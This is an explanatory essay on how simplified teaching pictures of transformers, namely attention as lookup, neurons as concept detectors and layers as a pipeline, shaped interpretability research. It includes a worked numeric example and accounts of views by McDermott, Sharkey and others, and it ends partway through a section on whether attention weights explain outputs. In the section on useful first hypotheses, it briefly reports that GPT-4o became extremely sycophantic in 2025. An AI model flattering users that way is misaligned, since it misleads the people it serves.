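# How simplified teaching pictures of transformers shaped interpretability research and its mistakes

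## How a transformer works and the three pictures used to teach it

The transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and GPT-3, ChatGPT and their successors are based on that design.

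A trained model follows a procedure that no programmer wrote. Interpretability research tries to recover that procedure by looking inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, attempts the hardest version of this task. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

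Most people, including future researchers, first learn about the transformer through simplified pictures. In one common picture, attention (the part of the network that moves information from word to word) looks words up like entries in a dictionary. In another, each neuron stands for a concept and activates when that concept is present. A third shows the layers as a pipeline, where each layer finishes its share of the work and passes the result on. Teaching pictures have to leave things out, and we need to look at the actual arithmetic to see what these ones omit.

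### One sentence from start to finish

Calvin University's *Self-Attention* (2026), a classroom handout, has students work through the unfinished sentence "the cat chases the", for which a good next word is "mouse". The sentence is short enough for students to follow every step, and the example uses invented numbers and vectors (lists of numbers) with only two entries. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that many lessons use as an example, has vectors with 12,288 entries.

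The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. Both occurrences of "the" get the same row, so the original design adds a second vector that encodes the position. In this example, the last "the" ends up with x = (1, 0). From here on, the model keeps one vector at each position and updates it by adding other vectors to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

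GPT-3 is a decoder-only transformer, so it lacks the separate encoder that Vaswani and colleagues used to read the source sentence. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, but the last position can still use the whole sentence.

A layer has two parts, and attention comes first. It consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value for that position. To find its output at the last "the", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every key (multiply matching entries, then add up). It divides the results by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, because dot products tend to grow with length and very large ones hamper training. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total,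 so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Let the query at the last position be (2, 1). The head's calculation then looks like this:

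| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| chases | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.16 | (0, 6) |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is about (2, 1). In a real head, the value vectors have far fewer entries than the stream, and a fourth matrix converts the result back to the stream's size. The values in the table already include that step, so their average is the head's output. The model adds this output to the stream, which becomes about (1, 0) + (2, 1) = (3, 1).

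The second part of the layer is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which Vaswani and colleagues call the feed-forward network. It treats each position separately:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and the max step turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers that come out of the max step are the neurons. Suppose there are two, and the incoming vector is (3, 1). The first neuron adds the vector's entries and subtracts 3, which gives 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. The second subtracts the first entry from the second, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the max step turns this into 0. Each neuron has an output vector, which is a row of W₂. The MLP multiplies this vector by the neuron's value and adds the result to the stream. If the first neuron's output vector is (0, 3) and b₂ is zero, the MLP's output is (0, 3), since the second neuron contributes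 nothing. The stream becomes (3, 1) + (0, 3) = (3, 4).

In shorthand, the layer replaces x with x + attention(x) + MLP(x). This is a little loose because the two parts run one after the other, as *Formulation*, a set of notes for an interpretability course, points out (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024). The MLP therefore reads a stream to which attention has already added, and the exact version is x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)). Real models also rescale the vectors at set points (layer normalisation), which the example omits.

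After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's vector. If "mouse" has the vector (0, 1), "dog" has (1, 0) and "of" has (1, −1), their scores are 4, 3 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 73%, 27% and under 1%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Since the stream is a sum, every score is a sum too. The score of 4 for "mouse" is the sum of 0 from the token's starting vector, 1 from attention and 3 from the MLP. Scores in a full-size model are also sums, but with many more terms. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads and 49,152 neurons, which makes 9,216 heads in total. Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, which is efficient to compute. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals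 multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results, so no head depends on any other in the same layer.

### How researchers take the calculation apart

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is an animal. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. For this reason, in the university lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) classifies probes as representational evidence and reserves the word "causal" for methods that intervene.

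Ablation is such an intervention. Researchers replace an internal value with a neutral one, such as zero, and see how the output changes. If they set the head's output in the example to zero, the MLP receives (1, 0), both neurons are at 0, and the score of "mouse" falls from 4 to 0. The head had added only 1 to that score directly; the other 3 came from a neuron that its output had switched on. Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes a real case in which researchers at Brown University disabled a single MLP in GPT-2, and the model stopped giving Warsaw as the capital of Poland.

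In patching, the replacement comes from another input. For example, researchers run the model on "the dog chases the", copy one head's output into the run on "the cat chases the", and see how the model's scores shift. The shift measures what that head contributes to the difference between the two runs.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that, according to researchers, together produce some behaviour. Lee and Trott's example is GPT-2 completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". By their summary, nine heads produce this completion: two mark the second "John" as a repeat, four use that mark to block copying of the name, and three copy the remaining name. Course slides from ILLC in Amsterdam, *Intro to Interpretability* (2025), define a circuit as all the relevant components and their function. That is a demanding standard, and Lee and Trott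 observe that the nine heads do not explain why the model expects a name there in the first place.

### Attention as looking words up

The terms query, key and value come from databases and search engines, and most lessons build on that origin. *Some Intuition on Attention and the Transformer* (Yan, 2023) uses a library, where the query is the reader's question, the keys are the titles on the books' spines and the values are the books' contents. Lee and Trott use a matchmaking service in which each word fills in one checklist of what it seeks and another of what it is. For example, "his" seeks a noun for a male person and is matched with "John". Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison use a search for restaurants open at 9 pm. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes every token as asking a question, posting an advertisement and preparing a contribution.

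The drawing that usually accompanies this explanation comes from *The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018), a blog post that many courses still use as an introduction. It shows one head's attention in the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", with the attention from "it" concentrated on "The Animal". The drawing represents pronoun resolution, which sounds like understanding, as lines between words. Alammar warned readers at the start that the post would "attempt to oversimplify things a bit". The Wisconsin slides credit all their visualisations to him. A more recent web lesson, *Attention*, uses nearly the same sentence with a cat and a mat, and lets the reader tap any word to make it the query.

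Much of this is accurate. The weights come from matching queries against keys, and a position can draw on any earlier position in a single step. Vaswani and colleagues reported that many heads appeared to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences, and suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret.

"Lookup" is the weakest part of the comparison between attention and a dictionary. *Self-Attention*, a course chapter from Adam Mickiewicz University, explains that an ordinary dictionary in a programming language returns one entry or an error. Attention replaces the exact match with a degree of similarity and the single entry with a weighted average. The weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot signal that nothing matched. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces resolution, and they gave the model several heads partly to compensate. The only true lookup is the first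 step, when the model fetches a token's vector from its table.

Drawings of attention weights also leave out the value vectors, which determine what the head moves. In the worked example, "cat" has four times the weight of "chases" but adds only about twice as much to the stream, because its value vector is shorter. The score of "mouse" depends on the second entry of the stream, and everything attention adds to that entry comes from "chases". But "cat" also matters, because the first neuron would have stayed at zero without its contribution. A picture with a thick line from "the" to "cat" shows none of this. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that where a head reads is separable from what it reads and writes. Researchers long disputed whether attention weights nevertheless show what a model uses.

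The line in the drawing leads to the vector at "animal". After the first layer, that vector represents more than the word, because it also holds information that earlier heads brought there from other positions. The drawing shows only one head in one layer, and *The Illustrated Transformer* notes that with all the heads added "things can be harder to interpret". The drawing also depicts an encoder, which reads the whole sentence at once. A second head in the same post links "it" to "tired", the word that settles which noun is meant. A decoder-only model hasn't read "tired" yet at the position of "it", so it can only use that clue at a later position.

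Even good tutorials disagree on details that the picture leaves open. *The Illustrated Transformer* describes a word as naturally giving the most weight to itself. Yan writes that a word isn't guaranteed to attend to itself at all, and the formula supports this. In the example, the last "the" gives itself a weight of 0.08.

Most current courses still teach attention as a lookup, but call it "soft". In *Transformers*, an MIT lecture, Shen (2026) starts from a tiny English–French dictionary with entries for apple, banana and lemon, and queries it for "orange". In the popular video lesson *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) imagine nouns asking whether any adjectives stand in front of them. They tell viewers that the example is made up, that the real behaviour of a head is much harder to parse, and that "who knows" what the query matrix does with words that are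 not nouns. Others do without the lookup metaphor. In *Attention and Transformers*, a Stanford lecture, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) introduce attention as an operation on sets of vectors. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, identifies it with kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that estimates a value as an average over similar cases. He writes that he could follow the mathematics of the 2017 paper but still not grasp what attention was supposed to be doing, and that several tutorials did not help. In the introduction to *Mathematics of LLMs* (2026), a writer with decades in statistics and linguistics similarly complains that "query", "key" and "head" were jargon without roots in either field.

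### The neuron as a concept detector

The second picture is older than the transformer. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, from a widely watched series of mathematics lessons, explains a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has two layers of 16 neurons each between its 784 input pixels and its ten possible answers. The lesson invites viewers to hope that each neuron in the first layer responds to a small edge, and each neuron in the second to a larger part such as a loop. A 9 would then activate the neurons for a loop at the top and a long line.

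The lesson presents this only as a hope, and the series later tests it. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, the trained network classifies about 96% of new digits correctly, but the answer to whether its neurons detect edges is "not at all!" Their weights look almost random, and the network confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5. Someone who watches only the first lesson comes away thinking that the network detects edges and loops.

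The same series gives a more exact version for transformers in *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), which builds a neuron for the basketball player Michael Jordan. Suppose one direction in the stream stands for the first name Michael and another for the last name Jordan. A neuron that reads the sum of both directions gets 2 when both names are present and at most 1 otherwise. Subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero leaves the neuron active only for the full name. Its output vector points in the direction for basketball, so the MLP then adds "basketball" to the stream. Lee and Trott take examples from Tel Aviv University research on a trained 16-layer model. A neuron in layer 6 responded to military phrases ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

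Sanderson and Sun are explicit that only part of the Jordan example carries over to trained models. A neuron's value does measure how far the stream points in some fixed direction, and the MLP adds the neuron's output vector when the neuron is active. But that direction may not match a concept. In the Jordan example, they started with the concept and chose weights to fit it, whereas training doesn't require a neuron's direction to match anything people have a word for. We know exactly what the first neuron of the worked example computes (it adds the entries and subtracts 3), but we have no name for it. Sanderson and Sun tell their viewers that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature, and they offer superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as a possible reason.

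Teaching has progressed further on neurons than on attention. Slides from UMass Amherst show famous neurons with a recognisable meaning, then add that even these respond to other things too and that most neurons have no clear meaning. Lessons now tend to include this caveat, but usually after the picture, and people remember the example.

### Layers as a pipeline

The usual diagram of a transformer is a stack of boxes. Vaswani and colleagues drew it that way, with arrows running up from box to box and a thin line, the residual connection, that leaves the main path before each box and rejoins it after. *The Illustrated Transformer* keeps this arrangement. Each encoder sends its output "upwards to the next encoder", and the post mentions the residual connection "around" each part late, as a detail.

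The boxes usually come with a story about what each one does. Lee and Trott draw a two-layer model processing "John wants his bank to cash the". The first layer identifies "wants" and "cash" as verbs, and the second identifies the bank as a financial one and "his" as referring to John. They label the model hypothetical, but add that, according to research, early layers deal with syntax and later ones with the passage as a whole. This resembles the progression from edges to loops to digits in the 3Blue1Brown lesson, with grammar in place of edges.

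The diagram correctly shows that the layers run in order. A component can use only what the layers before it have written, and a calculation that needs several steps in a row needs several layers. But the diagram obscures how the results travel. McCormick, who writes tutorials on transformers, long thought the side arrow meant that the network saves a small residue of the input and mixes it back in. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick describes discovering this mistake as a revelation. In fact, the whole input passes along the side path, and the box adds an adjustment to it. In the worked example, (1, 0) remains as one term of the sum that gives the final (3, 4).

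Other explanations of the residual connection are accurate but lead to the same misreading, because they make it sound like an accessory to the boxes. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, presents it as a remedy for a problem in training, which is also how McCormick had thought of it. Yan calls it a safety net in case a layer works badly.

Elhage and colleagues instead drew the stream as a straight line from input to output, with heads and MLPs beside it, reading from it and adding to it. The arithmetic is the same apart from the treatment of layer normalisation, which McCormick calls a real but apparently minor complication, but the drawing creates different expectations. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so layer 40 can read layer 3's output directly, even if the layers between have not touched it. Lee and Trott convey some of this without the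 diagram by comparing the stream to scratch space, where later layers can read and modify earlier layers' notes.

Ordinary courses now teach this redrawn picture, often alongside the old one. Slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) define residual connections as a way for information to bypass a layer, then call the residual stream "a better view", with a figure from the standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin. A workshop at LUMS (2026) shows the stacked boxes under a note that each block writes into the stream. Interpretability researchers use the old layout too. In a Bau Lab lecture (2026), David Bau draws the transformer on its side, with layers of neurons running from left to right. The latest release of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), contains the first half of a new chapter on interpretability.

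McCormick replaces the stack with an assembly line, where each module adjusts the vector as it passes. This fits well with how modules add to the vector, but it still shows a single line with one order of work. For small models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues expand the layers into a sum over all the paths from input to output, including one that skips every layer. The architecture doesn't determine which of those paths a trained model relies on.

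## Four views of what the pictures did to research

Researchers started looking inside neural networks with something like these three pictures in mind, and some of their conclusions turned out to be wrong. People who have written about this history disagree about how much the pictures contributed to these mistakes. Their answers fall into four views, but the same person can support more than one. Lee Sharkey, for example, supplies the main argument for two. Most of the writers below were discussing interpretability research, or AI in general, rather than any particular tutorial.

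### Useful first hypotheses

Anyone who studies an unfamiliar system needs a first guess about what it contains. On the most favourable view, the pictures supplied such guesses, their creators admitted that the pictures were simplified, and experiments then corrected the guesses, as usually happens in research. Some of the lessons fit this view well. 3Blue1Brown later tested its own hope that neurons would detect edges, and *The Illustrated Transformer* opened with a warning that it simplified.

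Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the research that grew out of such guesses. He wrote it for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised in August 2025. Potts had seen neural networks go from being ridiculed to being central to AI, so he was reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research and preferred to judge them "claim by claim". He disagrees with people who think that nobody can understand large networks. These are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, he argues, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists are still working to understand.

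Potts answers people who think interpretability has improved nothing by listing work that led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. The discovery of induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding where it occurred before, led to better versions of the state space model, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers also studied oddities in attention for a long time, which led to further improvements. One such oddity is the "attention sink", a token that collects a large share of the weight almost regardless of the sentence. Potts grants that some of this work may have been ad hoc and relied on intuition, but he still counts it as interpretability.

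Two of Potts's examples fit the favourable view, though he doesn't defend the teaching pictures by name. An induction head behaves much like a lookup, since it matches the current token against earlier ones and copies what came next. Attention sinks don't fit the lookup picture because the token that gets the weight has little to do with the query. Researchers who began with that picture could find both, and could learn from the sinks where it fails. But a useful discovery about attention doesn't prove that a tutorial helped anyone make it.

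Potts is less positive about AI safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with better training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite in this area.

The favourable view depends on researchers actually testing their guesses. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for such testing in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that intuition is a good starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong, but that the field relied too heavily on intuition alone, and that in some cases this had caused "illusory progress". Their case studies were saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a network's decision, and research on what single neurons respond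 to. Drawings of attention weights closely resemble saliency methods, and the neuron research is a programme of experiments based on the concept-detector picture.

### Names and drawings that assumed the answer

A harsher view is that the names and drawings implied, from the start, conclusions that nobody had shown. The complaint is older than deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called one bad habit of AI researchers the "wishful mnemonic", a mnemonic being a name that reminds a programmer what part of a program is for. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage: a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether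 the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

McDermott criticized plain labels as well as grand words. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a programmer's appreciation of the paper, notes that McDermott spent three pages on "is a", the label programmers put on links such as the one from "canary" to "bird". His complaint therefore also applies to modest technical terms like "key" and "value". McDermott admitted to the same faults and expected other fields to turn out no better, though he added that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper".

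McDermott's test is easy to apply to an attention head. Renamed G0034, the head computes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that come from dot products. Anyone who claims that the head works out what "it" refers to has to show this with an experiment. A drawing with a thick line from "it" to "animal" implies the same claim, so it needs the same evidence.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who describes attention as kernel smoothing, thinks the names in this literature are reason enough to put McDermott's critique back into the basic AI curriculum. He calls the name "attention" "at best a joke" because human attention selects, whereas a head gives some weight to every available vector. He also objects that what a person attends to depends on their current state, while a head's weights depend only on how similar the vectors are. He minds "transformer" much less, since he considers it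 vague and uninformative but not actively misleading.

Both reasons are weaker than they seem. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a head can put nearly all its weight on one token, which is selective enough for most purposes. The query comes from the residual stream, which by the later layers reflects much of what the model has already computed, so the weights do depend on something like a current state. But readers can only learn this from the arithmetic and from experiments on trained models, because the word "attention" is no evidence for it. Shalizi tells readers not to treat his notes as authoritative, and says that the scare quotes in their title come partly from jealousy and fear.

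Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the words "neural" and "learning", and to the names of tests. When a model gets a high score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, journalists naturally write that machines understand language, whatever the test measures. The enormous improvements in models since 2021 don't affect this argument, which is about what a particular score showed at the time. Mitchell argues that such terms can unconsciously shape how experts think, even if experts consider them only shorthand.

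Phil Agre, who had worked in AI and tried to reform it, described how this might happen. In an essay that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes at length, he argued that the practical aim of AI was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as "planning" and "choosing". He thought the vagueness of these words made methods look more widely applicable than they were and kept designers from thinking of alternatives, though he did not accuse anyone of conscious deception.

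LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give the current version of the complaint in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, where they coin the word "glosslighting". It means using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience hears the familiar meaning but the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. The speaker doesn't have to intend this effect, as long as it is foreseeable. One of their examples is "chain of thought", the name for the text that a model writes on the way to its answer. Wei and colleagues, whose paper made the method popular, left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", but wrote in their title that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

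This example is a problem for the favourable view, which credits the pictures for the caveats that came with them. Someone who reads only the title gets the conclusion without the caveat, and the same can happen to someone who watches only the first 3Blue1Brown lesson.

McDermott, Mitchell and Shalizi all give good reasons to expect names to mislead people, but none measures how much. Many of Mitchell's examples come from interviews, publicity and headlines, so they are better evidence about what the public heard than about what researchers did. Agre's second effect would matter most for research, because a scientist who can't think of an alternative won't test it. It is also the hardest to document, because there is no record of the experiments that researchers never thought of.

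### Corrections that are pictures too

Another view is that the pictures that replaced the early ones are simplified too. On this view, researchers didn't simply move from crude pictures to accurate ones when they gave up on single neurons, worked out superposition and built tools to separate the features. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), the written version of a talk at Google DeepMind, gives the best support for this view. Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, borrows from Thomas Kuhn's account of how science changes. In that account, researchers in an established field share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Their normal work turns up anomalies that the paradigm can't explain. When enough anomalies pile up, the field goes into crisis and eventually adopts another paradigm. Sharkey thinks the same cycle happens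 on a smaller scale within fields, and he calls the smaller paradigms waves.

Sharkey's first wave of mechanistic interpretability runs from about 2012 to 2021. Some people in deep learning doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so simply finding and documenting some was a contribution. By 2020 researchers were confident enough to call features the fundamental unit of neural networks. The anomaly that ended this wave was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. As far as he knows, Nguyen and colleagues were the first to identify such neurons in deep networks, in 2016, and Chris Olah was the first to stress, in 2018, how serious a problem they were for this kind of research.

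The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, a detailed study by Elhage and colleagues. Under superposition, neurons and features can't match one to one, so polysemantic neurons are what we should expect. Researchers soon turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They now studied directions where they had once studied neurons. By 2025 this wave had anomalies of its own, and Sharkey lists the following:

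- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to take up several dimensions, and there is no general way to find them or to tell where one stops.
- Features lie in particular geometric arrangements, which the theory doesn't explain.
- A small autoencoder misses some features, but the features in a larger one are not basic units either.
- One feature can split into several narrower ones, and a specific feature can absorb cases that a general one should cover. Sharkey takes this as a sign that sparsity is not really the right thing to optimise.
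- It is unclear what it means for a representation to spread over several layers or attention heads. Researchers have proposed partial solutions, but these don't fit together.
- Attempts to use sparse features for practical tasks have had mixed results.

Sharkey thinks these problems had put the second wave into crisis, and that a 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues on practical uses was the last straw. He adds that the wave still has committed supporters and produces good work.

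He also now believes that many of the other problems follow from the missing definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace one source of the confusion to researchers sometimes using "feature" for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part a vehicle and the property its content. This distinction separates the question of what the model represents from the question of which parts of the model represent it. The picture of one neuron per concept obscures the difference between these questions, and so does the newer picture of one direction per concept.

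Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, agreed that people had been sloppy with words like "feature", "representation" and "circuit", but called this excusable, and arguably even a good idea while researchers understand so little. His comment applies the favourable view to the corrections.

Sharkey hopes that parts of a third wave will come from parameter decomposition, a method he and others are developing that splits up a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up its activations. The components have to add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need only a few of them. Sharkey calls such components mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one. Shai doubted that this was so different, and to show why, rewrote some of Sharkey's paragraphs to argue for "Activation Decomposition", with few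 other changes. Another commenter asked what would happen if the method left one large component that nobody could explain. Sharkey replied to Shai that he had never called the method a new wave, and that it resembles second-wave work because he and his colleagues designed it to solve second-wave problems. He still expected it to make words like "feature" less confusing.

Williams and colleagues question the assumption, in Sharkey's list, that a network has one correct set of parts. Without that assumption, feature splitting no longer looks like a failure. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without deciding which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network may also depend on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. If they are right, "the features of the model" is a simplified picture too, and some of the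 anomalies come from that picture. Some simplified pictures are still better than others. Superposition, for example, offers an explanation of polysemantic neurons, which the picture of one neuron per concept could not explain.

### Ideas older than the transformer

Sharkey also thinks that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm all along, although people often call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers haven't yet agreed on basic ideas. He thinks they inherited the paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. His post doesn't discuss the field's tutorials, but if he is right, they deserve little blame, because they repeated what researchers already believed.

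Sharkey finds ideas inherited from connectionism and neuroscience almost everywhere in interpretability research. Connectionists and neuroscientists already held that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that abstract concepts build on simpler ones. Sharkey traces the idea that representations can lie on top of one another to Smolensky's work in 1990. To find out what a neuron does, interpretability researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, which is basically what Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959 with neurons in animals. They also ablate parts of a network, much as neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain. Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field had described by 1996. The celebrated findings are similar too. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in 2005, and Goh and colleagues reported a "Donald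 Trump neuron" in an artificial network in 2021.

The dates support Sharkey on two of the three pictures, since the neuron that detects a concept and the hierarchy from simple to abstract are both older than the transformer. The third picture, attention as lookup, is not on his list, and its vocabulary comes from databases, so an inheritance from brain science can't explain mistakes about attention weights. New researchers also have to learn old ideas somewhere, and lessons are one obvious source.

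Sharkey himself notes that neuroscientists had known since perhaps 1998 that some neurons respond to a mixture of things, which they called mixed selectivity. The first wave's researchers got into trouble because they adopted the idea of a neuron that responds to one thing, but not this finding. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation" but doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that a neuron that responds to one thing makes a simpler and more memorable picture. If so, teaching may deserve some of the blame after all.

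A reader with a background in neuroscience raised other objections in the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. The reader thought it was a stretch to credit the inherited ideas to neuroscience, because they seem to date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were much more mixed together. The reader also found some of the parallels in method "surface-level". Scientists in almost every field turn something up or down and watch what happens, so interpretability researchers would surely have arrived at ablation without brain science. The reader was more convinced by the parallel in using dimensionality reduction to look for cycles in activations.

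Another commenter objected that Sharkey had left out explainable AI, the wider field that studies how to explain models' decisions. The commenter said that people coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set Olah's research apart from approaches with known weaknesses, and then repeatedly ran into the same weaknesses. If so, researchers could have found the warnings they needed in machine learning, without going to neuroscience.

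Shai agreed that the field had inherited its framework, but thought this had done more damage than Sharkey believed. Because experiments on artificial networks are easy to run, Shai took the limited results so far as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Shai also asked what difference it makes whether the field has a paradigm, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it makes much. Sharkey thought that knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount. He had labelled the post "vague and handwavy" from the start, and he accepted that people who see the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

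### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much sloppiness is acceptable in a young field. But much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

How we judge the lookup drawings depends on what attention weights show. The drawings were a fair first hypothesis that needed only some refinement if a head's weights reliably indicate which tokens the model used. But if researchers can change the weights a great deal without changing the output, the drawings gave an explanation that nobody had established.

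Candidates for the right unit for describing a network include neurons, sparse directions and Sharkey's mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would add that the right unit may depend on the purpose. The move from neurons to directions was a correction only if directions are better for predicting and controlling what a model does. Otherwise, researchers have replaced one simplified picture with another.

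A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, but the steps of its reasoning may not follow that order. Researchers took the idea of a hierarchy from the study of vision, and it suggests that the steps do follow the layers, each layer building on the one before. However, the residual stream also lets a model work on several parts of a problem in parallel, or spread one step over many layers. Researchers can test whether the steps follow the layers by looking for intermediate results at each depth, and by removing or swapping layers to see what breaks.

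Finding out what caused the errors requires evidence about researchers, which experiments on models can't provide. To blame the names and drawings, we would want evidence that people who relied on them drew conclusions that people who worked from the arithmetic did not. If ideas inherited from neuroscience or connectionism were to blame, we would want to find the same errors earlier in those fields. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate because the lessons that taught people the pictures often taught them the older ideas as well.

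## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could have the "side benefit" of making models easier to interpret, and they supported this with example plots in an appendix. Other researchers went much further, using such plots to study what a model had learned about language or to explain why it gave a particular answer. Explaining an answer this way works only if the attention weights show which words the answer depended on, and in 2019 several groups began to test whether they do.

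### From example plots to explanations

Researchers plotted attention before the transformer existed. Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced attention for machine translation, plotted how much weight their network gave each source word as it produced each translated word. The source words with the most weight were often translations of the word being produced. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe this as the first time anyone visualised attention to inspect a model.

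Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, brought the plots to newer language models with a free tool, BertViz. It draws lines between tokens, thicker for larger weights, for any head in GPT-2 or in BERT, a Google model that reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words. One example starts "The doctor asked the nurse a question." If the next sentence began with "She", GPT-2 continued as if "She" were the nurse, and if it began with "He", as if "He" were the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", so Vig suggested that head as a possible source of gender bias. The plot is consistent with this, but Vig hadn't changed the head to see whether the continuation changed too. Vig listed measuring how attention affects predictions as future work, along with drawing the value vectors.

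In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) scored attention heads instead of inspecting plots. For each word, they took the other word that a head attended to most as that head's prediction, and they did this for all 144 of BERT's heads. They compared the predictions with linguists' annotations of newspaper sentences and with a crude rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

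| Grammatical relation | Best head, % correct | Fixed-distance rule, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads follow particular relations closely, but no single head follows grammar as a whole. One head came close to the pattern in the drawing of "it" and "animal". Given a pronoun, the head attended most to an earlier mention of the same thing 64% of the time. Picking the nearest mention was correct 29% of the time, and a simple set of rules was correct 70% of the time.

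Clark and colleagues said they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. A head that tracks direct objects interested them even if BERT didn't always use it. Many others ignored this distinction. Three years later, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still called attention weights "a direct indication" of what a model finds most important, though it also reported that researchers disputed this.

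### Changing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the stronger claim. Their main networks were LSTMs rather than transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state. Theirs read in both directions, so the vector at each word already reflected the words around it. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a last layer turned the average into an answer, such as whether a film review was positive or whether a hospital note described a diabetic.

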